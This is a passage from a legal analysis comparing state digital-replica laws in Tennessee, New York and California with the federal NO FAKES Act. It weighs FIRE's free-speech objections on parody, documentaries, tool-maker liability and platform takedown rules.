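The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, won a more useful change. The draft exemptions carried the same First Amendment condition as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and the association argued that this condition negated the exemptions' benefit. Bauer-Kahan agreed to delete it, so a Californian parodist now has to prove only that the use is parody. SAG-AFTRA, the bill's main backer, still got its law without the condition, so Tennessee's legislators would struggle to show that they needed it.

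### Satire, biography and fake recordings

Both states exempt satire, parody and criticism without requiring a label. They also exempt news and political campaigns. A comedian who uses a dead singer's voice to mock the record business should be exempt in either state, though a judge may still have to decide whether the song is satire or just a new song.

The states differ more over invented stories about real people. Suppose a studio makes a comedy in which a dead film star's replica plays her solving a fictional murder. New York exempts portrayals of performers as themselves, so the studio's main risk would be that a wholly invented plot goes beyond "some degree of fictionalization". California exempts such a portrayal only in a documentary or "in a historical or biographical manner", so the comedy probably would not qualify. California's draft had exempted portrayals of people as themselves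 in any audiovisual work, but the amendments that deleted the First Amendment condition also narrowed this exemption.

Neither state exempts a digital replica used in an ordinary fictional role. The laws are meant to cover performances like Peter Cushing's reappearance as Grand Moff Tarkin in the 2016 *Star Wars* film *Rogue One*, twenty-two years after his death, for which his estate had given permission. A studio could still hire a human lookalike for such a part without facing a replica claim, because both states' definitions of a digital replica cover only computer-generated imitations.

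California's exemption for documentaries and biographies does not apply if the film-maker sets out to convince audiences that the work is an "authentic recording" that the dead person really took part in, and succeeds. New York's exemption for documentaries has no such test. In the documentary *Roadrunner* (2021), the director used software to voice words that the chef Anthony Bourdain had written, and did not tell audiences which lines were synthetic. A similar film could lose California's exemption today, although its lawyers might reply that "the work" means the whole film and not a few lines of narration.

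FIRE's principles do not settle whether California's limit is acceptable. The limit resembles a fraud rule because it requires both intent to deceive and actual deception. But FIRE also argues that the First Amendment has no general exception for false speech, and a fake recording may not cheat anyone out of money or damage anyone's reputation. The limit is easiest to defend when a producer sells invented material as a lost recording.

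### Contracts with living performers

AB 2602, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1836, governs contracts in which performers agree to digital replicas. It targets clauses that let a producer use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. The law's two safeguards are a "reasonably specific description" of how the producer will use the replica and representation of the performer by a lawyer or union.

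Summaries disagree about whether a contract needs both. ArentFox Schiff's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills Into Law* treats both as required, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026) states that either defect makes a clause unenforceable. Covington's *California Passes Digital Replica Legislation as Congress Considers Federal Approach* (2024) treats either as sufficient. Covington's reading fits the statute better, because Labor Code section 927 makes a clause unenforceable only if it has both defects. The law sets no damages, but a producer cannot enforce a defective clause. New York has had its own law on replica contracts since January 2025, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*.

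The free-speech objection is much weaker against AB 2602 than against AB 1836, which restricts people who never dealt with the estate. AB 2602 restricts only producers who want to enforce a contract with a performer. It does not ban any film, and a producer can use the replica as planned by writing a clear clause and letting the performer have a representative. It does not affect parodists, who have no contract with the performer. The Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that the First Amendment does not exempt newspapers from the ordinary law on promises.

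A law about contracts can still violate the First Amendment. In 1991, the Supreme Court struck down New York's "Son of Sam" law, which took the money criminals earned from contracts for books about their crimes. That law singled out works by their subject, whereas California's AB 2602 applies regardless of a film's subject. Under AB 2602, a producer may drop a scene because renegotiating costs too much, but most employment rules impose similar costs.

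California has since strengthened its commercial right for living people. GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026) reproduces the law Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, which adds digital replicas to the "voice" and "likeness" that advertisers and merchandisers may not use without consent. Under the state's usual rule, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The statute would have helped Bette Midler if Ford had cloned her voice with software, but it still would not cover imitation by the backing singer Ford actually hired. FIRE accepts that people can be held liable for this kind of commercial appropriation. SB 1111 also extends existing impersonation crimes to replicas, but only when someone uses the replica with intent to impersonate.

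### Platforms and makers of software

Neither state's replica ban has a provision like Tennessee's on tools. New York's ban applies to someone who knowingly uses a replica in a film, recording or live performance, so it should not reach a company that only sells cloning software. California's ban poses more risk to companies like Suno because it covers whoever "produces" the replica. A service that generates a song in a dead singer's voice arguably does that, and lack of knowledge would not be a defense.

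In 2025, the California Legislature passed *SB 11*, which would have required companies that offer replica tools to warn customers about unlawful use. Governor Newsom vetoed it because of the warning requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and SB 1111 left the warning out.

Under New York's S.8391, a service that displays or sells visual or audiovisual works can lose its immunity if it receives a good-faith complaint from the rights holder and does not remove the work as soon as "technically and practically feasible". Section 50-f gives the person who posted the work no procedure for contesting the complaint. A cautious platform may therefore remove a docudrama that the law allows, so the law could chill speech even without a lawsuit.

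### Kohls v. Bonta

Among court decisions on AI likenesses, FIRE most readily cites one about elections. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as a parody, in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said that such videos should be illegal. On 17 September, the day he approved AB 1836 and AB 2602, Newsom also signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued.

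AB 2839 prohibited distributing certain "materially deceptive" content about candidates and elections around the time of a vote. It allowed parody only with a label as large as the largest other text in the video. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material. Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, finding that the required label would have filled Kohls's entire screen. In August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. He ruled against AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. At the start of 2026 FIRE still described the election statute as struck down. Other courts need not follow these trial court decisions, and the Ninth Circuit could reverse them.

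*Kohls* supports FIRE's view that using AI does not reduce a speaker's protection. It would also help anyone challenging a law that made parody lawful only with an oversized label. The replica bans in New York and California have no such requirement, and they exempt satire and political campaigns. Kohls's video would fall outside both bans because Harris is alive, and the exemptions would protect it even if she were dead.

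*Kohls* is less useful to a studio that wants to cast a dead actor without consent. California defended AB 2839 as a way to protect elections from deception, and courts are especially suspicious of governments that police the truth of political speech. AB 1836 protects an economic interest that belongs to particular heirs, and only someone with a stake in it can sue. In *Comedy III*, California's Supreme Court accepted that the state may protect such an interest, but said that celebrities cannot use that protection to block "caricature, parody and satire". A studio would therefore do better to argue that its film transforms the actor's likeness than to rely on *Kohls*, though an exact replica playing a conventional role would make that argument difficult.

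## How FIRE's criticism of the federal NO FAKES Act differs

The NO FAKES Act would give every individual, living or dead, a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. FIRE has criticised this bill by name and in detail, in an article on U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025). Sponsors introduced a revised bill, U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), on 20 May 2026. It is S.4591 in the Senate and, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the fourth version in roughly three years.

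### The bill in 2026

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on 18 June (Manfredi 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*). Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt nonetheless raised First Amendment concerns at the meeting, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The committee also replaced the May text with an amended one, which changes the answer to one of FIRE's objections.

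On 30 September Cruz blocked Senator Marsha Blackburn's attempt to advance the deepfake bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico. A single senator can normally do this only when sponsors ask to pass a bill by unanimous consent, so Senate leaders could still schedule an ordinary vote. No report of such a vote had appeared by early December. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

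FIRE has opposed the new text as part of a coalition. The day before the committee vote, *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026) announced a letter urging senators not to advance the bill. Mullin's organisation, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), lists FIRE among the ten signatories, along with the American Civil Liberties Union and the R Street Institute. FIRE had not signed a similar July 2025 letter, published by CDT (2025). FIRE's own article still explains its reasoning more fully.

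### The teacher and the false impression

FIRE's opening example is a fourth-grade teacher who uses AI to make a video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy, and then faces thousands of dollars in damages because it looks too real. That amount is realistic, since the 2026 text sets minimum damages of $5,000 per work for an individual. But the text also has an exemption, which CMS describes as new, for accredited non-profit schools and their employees acting within their jobs, as long as the school seeks no commercial advantage. This should protect FIRE's teacher, although the bill does not define "accredited" and many primary schools have no formal accreditation. A comparable exemption in copyright law solves that problem by accepting state certification.

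Libraries and archives also gained an exemption, a year after the Library Copyright Alliance's *NO FAKES Letter* (2025) asked for one. The alliance also wanted "education" added to the bill's list of protected purposes, but the sponsors did not add it. A teacher who posts history videos on a personal channel therefore has less protection than one who shows them in class. The schools exemption helps university researchers but not the documentary-makers, artists and writers whom FIRE also mentions.

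They would have to rely on the bill's exceptions for particular kinds of work. One covers portrayals of people as themselves in documentaries and historical or biographical works, but it does not apply if the replica creates the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. FIRE says this condition "swallows the exception" and endangers any realistic recreation.

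That goes too far, because no sensible viewer would think Reagan had recorded a realistic video of himself greeting a class of 2026. A video of him at his desk delivering what looks like a lost address from 1985 might give that impression, though. The documentary-maker in FIRE's example, who patches gaps in archive footage, is at greater risk because the patches work only if viewers do not notice them. The federal bill is also stricter than California's law here, since it does not require that the film-maker meant to deceive anyone.

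Under the bill, a disclaimer is not a defence, even if it tells viewers that AI made the replica. A court could still treat the disclaimer as evidence that nobody got a false impression. The committee specified that a disclaimer "shall not constitute evidence" in a separate clause on coincidental resemblance, but it put no such rule in the documentary exception.

### "Bona fide" news and satire

FIRE objects that the NO FAKES Act's news exception covers only "bona fide" news in which the replica is the subject of the story or materially relevant to it. It predicts that lawyers will have to review every story about a political deepfake. This is one of FIRE's weaker objections, because the deepfake is clearly the subject of such a story. The condition would mainly affect programmes that use a replica as decoration.

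FIRE's other prediction, that politicians will sue journalists over coverage they dislike, is more plausible. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that several of the bill's supporters praise it as a way to stop misinformation that embarrasses them. The bill's rules on legal fees would encourage such suits. A winning plaintiff always recovers reasonable fees, but a winning defendant recovers them only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith, so a small publisher could defeat a senator's claim and still be ruined by its legal fees.

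The wording on satire deserves more of FIRE's attention than the wording on news. The bill protects commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody only if they are "bona fide" and the use is "consistent with the public interest". The First Amendment has no such requirement. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude mock advertisement about the preacher Jerry Falwell without requiring the magazine to show that the joke served the public. A judge could read the bill's phrase as describing what satire generally does, but a satirist deciding whether to publish cannot count on that. The 2026 revision did not fix this problem.

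### Seventy years of control

FIRE also complains that families would gain "enduring control" over how people can portray the dead. Under the 2026 text, the right lasts ten years after death. Heirs can then renew it for five years at a time, up to seventy years, if they show that someone with permission has recently used the person's voice or likeness in public.

Reagan died in June 2004. Under the May version, his heirs had probably lost their chance to claim the right, because the first renewal period would have closed in 2014. The committee's version would let heirs of people who died at least ten years before enactment register within ninety days of the law taking effect, if they can show authorised use in the two years before enactment. It also counts having a film or recording on sale as use, so a studio's sales of Reagan's film *Kings Row* (1942) should be enough. His heirs could then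 hold the right until 2074.

Rights holders might plausibly use the NO FAKES Act against political commentary. In October 2025 the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation objected to an Ontario government advertisement that quoted Reagan's 1987 radio address against tariffs, and said it was reviewing its legal options. Ontario had edited a real recording, which the bill might not cover. If the advertisement had used a cloned voice, whoever held the right to Reagan's voice could have demanded its removal, and Ontario would have had to argue that it was commentary.

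### Makers of AI tools

FIRE's objection to tool-maker liability is much weaker against the 2026 text. FIRE warns that the phrase "primarily designed" could catch open-source developers whose models "sometimes output a voice or face" resembling a real person. The 2026 text covers tools primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", as well as tools that have little other commercial use or are marketed for that purpose. A separate clause protects distributors of other tools from liability for replicas that users publish. A general music generator should therefore avoid liability, as should a voice-cloning service that lets customers upload any sample, unless its provider markets it as a way to copy a named singer.

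The standard is also less novel than FIRE implies. Congress used nearly the same three-part test in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 for devices that break copy protection, and courts have applied it since. The developer still at risk is one who releases a model of a single person. Even that developer has a possible defence, because the bill covers replicas made without authorisation from the person, the right holder "or the law". A developer whose model is built to parody a president could argue that the law authorises parody.

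### Takedown on complaint

FIRE's most effective criticism is of the bill's takedown system, which is also modelled on the DMCA. A person who objects to a replica sends the platform a notice, which needs only an electronic signature and a statement of good-faith belief that no exception applies. To keep its immunity, the platform must remove the item as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible". Sites that mainly host users' uploads must also remove later copies that match the item's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file or work.

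FIRE expects platforms to "delete first and ask questions never". The Cato Institute cites studies showing that many companies already remove material under similar systems without assessing it, and expects small platforms to comply blindly. They have good reason to, because a platform that has tried in good faith to follow the rules still owes at least $25,000 per work if it wrongly leaves a replica up. One that has not tried can owe up to $750,000. EFF overstates the risk by writing as if any platform that guesses wrong could owe the higher figure. But it is right about a more serious defect. The bill reduces damages for a platform that reasonably believed an item was not a replica, but not for one that reasonably believed it was parody.

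EFF is less convincing about filters. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) warns that platforms would have to look for anything that might be a replica. The bill requires them to find matches for the item in the notice, and it expressly imposes no wider duty to monitor. Platforms would still remove a repost of the identical clip with a caption exposing it as fake.

The sponsors' main answer is a counter-notice, by which the person who posted the item can ask for its return. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) presents it as a protection for free speech. It is a real improvement, but a satirist would find it hard to use:

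- The satirist must sign on paper before a notary, give a home or business address, and explain under penalty of perjury why an exception applies.
- The platform may restore the item but does not have to.
- If it does, it must wait at least fourteen days, and the item stays down if the complainant sues.

The DMCA accepts an electronic signature and sets both an earliest and a latest date for restoration. Under the federal bill, a comedian whose mock campaign ad came down two weeks before an election could not expect it back before polling day. An anonymous poster would not stay anonymous for long either, because a complainant can get a subpoena for the poster's identity from a court clerk without a judge reviewing the claim.

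The 2026 text punishes abusive complaints more heavily than copyright law does. Someone who knowingly misrepresents the facts, or fails to consider the exceptions in good faith, owes at least $25,000. That should discourage companies from sending thousands of notices without checking them. It will do less to deter a politician who considers the exceptions in good faith but wrongly decides that a work is not a parody. CDT criticized the 2025 bill for not requiring a complainant's judgment to be objectively reasonable, and the 2026 text does not require this either.

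### The split over Section 230

A national takedown duty would matter most where platforms can now ignore state publicity claims. Platforms' immunity under Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and courts disagree about whether the exception covers a state right of publicity.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites carrying stolen pictures. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal law, so the companies were immune from the publisher's California publicity claim. It reasoned that state laws vary widely and that exposing websites to all of them would defeat the statute's purpose. The Third Circuit disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), brought by Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader who had found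 a security-camera photograph of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The court ruled 2–1 that "any law" in the exception includes state law and that the right of publicity is a form of intellectual property.

*Hepp* follows the words of the statute more closely, though the Ninth Circuit had a fair practical point. The Ninth Circuit's ruling matters more because many large platforms are based in California. The NO FAKES Act would avoid the dispute by creating a federal right and declaring it intellectual property for this purpose. Platforms would then face replica claims in the Ninth Circuit as well as the Third. The two courts would still disagree about claims under state law.

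### The supporters' case

The bill would create less of a single national rule than its supporters suggest. It would preempt, or override, state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive, so a song-maker in Nashville would face both laws. California's ban on replicas of the dead, which took effect one day before the cutoff, would also survive. New York's replica claim existed on that date, but legislators greatly expanded it in December 2025. The expansion would probably be overridden, and a court would have to decide whether the older, narrower claim took effect again. Before the committee vote, S&P Global reports, the trade group NetChoice made the broader objection that a bill which leaves state replica laws intact sets no national standard.

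Supporters of the bill also point to its written exceptions. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, from the record industry trade body RIAA, quotes a White House framework that recommends a federal replica law with clear exceptions for parody, satire and news. The same sentence of the framework also lists "other expressive works protected by the First Amendment" among the exceptions, but the bill has no general exception for such works. A novelist who wants to use a senator's cloned voice in an audio drama would have to fit the work into one of the bill's listed categories.

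The best argument for the bill is that it would protect people who are not famous. Senator Chris Coons, its lead sponsor, says that nobody should have to worry about a stolen voice, "whether they're Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington". Senator Marsha Blackburn's office gives the example of a Baltimore school athletic director who used AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks. Defamation law already covers this, as FIRE would answer, but a suit takes months or years, and Section 230 protects the platform that keeps the recording up in the meantime. The principal would also struggle to use a right of publicity that protects the commercial value of a well-known voice.

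That gap is real, but it does not justify everything in the bill. The Take It Down Act of 2025 addresses the cruellest fakes by requiring platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. A law on damaging fakes of private people could work the same way without giving film stars' heirs a seventy-year right.

### Four laws and one Reagan video

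Two of FIRE's objections apply to the state laws as much as to the federal bill. All four cover some noncommercial uses, and all leave speakers unsure about some exceptions. FIRE's objection to tool-maker liability applies to Tennessee's law and the federal bill, and to some extent to California's law, which covers anyone who "produces" a replica. Its objection to nationwide takedowns applies only to the federal bill, though New York has a takedown rule limited to replicas of dead performers.

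| | NO FAKES Act, June 2026 text | Tennessee | New York replica claim | California replica claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Everyone, living or dead | Everyone, living or dead | New York performers who died on or after 29 May 2021 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value |
| Non-commercial uses | Yes, if public | Yes for voices, doubtful for pictures | Yes, in films, recordings and live music | Yes, in films and recordings |
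| Exceptions | News, documentary, satire and others, with conditions; schools and libraries | News, satire and others, only as far as the First Amendment protects them | News, satire, docudrama, biography and others | News, satire, documentary, biography and others |
| Tool-makers | Liable for tools aimed at specific people | Liable for tools whose main function is to copy a particular person | No provision | No separate provision |
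| Platforms | Takedown, with counter-notice | No takedown procedure | Takedown, without counter-notice | No takedown procedure |
| Duration | Ten years after death, renewable up to seventy | At least ten years after death, then as long as use continues | Forty years after death | Seventy years after death |

The teacher in FIRE's example would not be liable under New York's law, because Reagan died in California seventeen years before New York's post-mortem right began. California's law covers Reagan, but its exemption should apply because a lesson on the Cold War is a historical portrayal and the teacher does not intend to pass the replica off as a real recording. The federal bill would exempt the teacher as a school employee, assuming the school counts as accredited.

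Tennessee is the riskiest place to show the video. Its law has no exemption for schools, and it covers Reagan's voice even when nobody makes money from it. The teacher could argue that one classroom is not "the public", that a court should apply the law of Reagan's home state, or that the video is scholarship. The last argument succeeds only if the First Amendment protects the video, which it almost certainly does. If the teacher posted the video online, they would lose the classroom argument in Tennessee and perhaps the school exemption under the federal bill, and Reagan's heirs could have it removed with a single notice.
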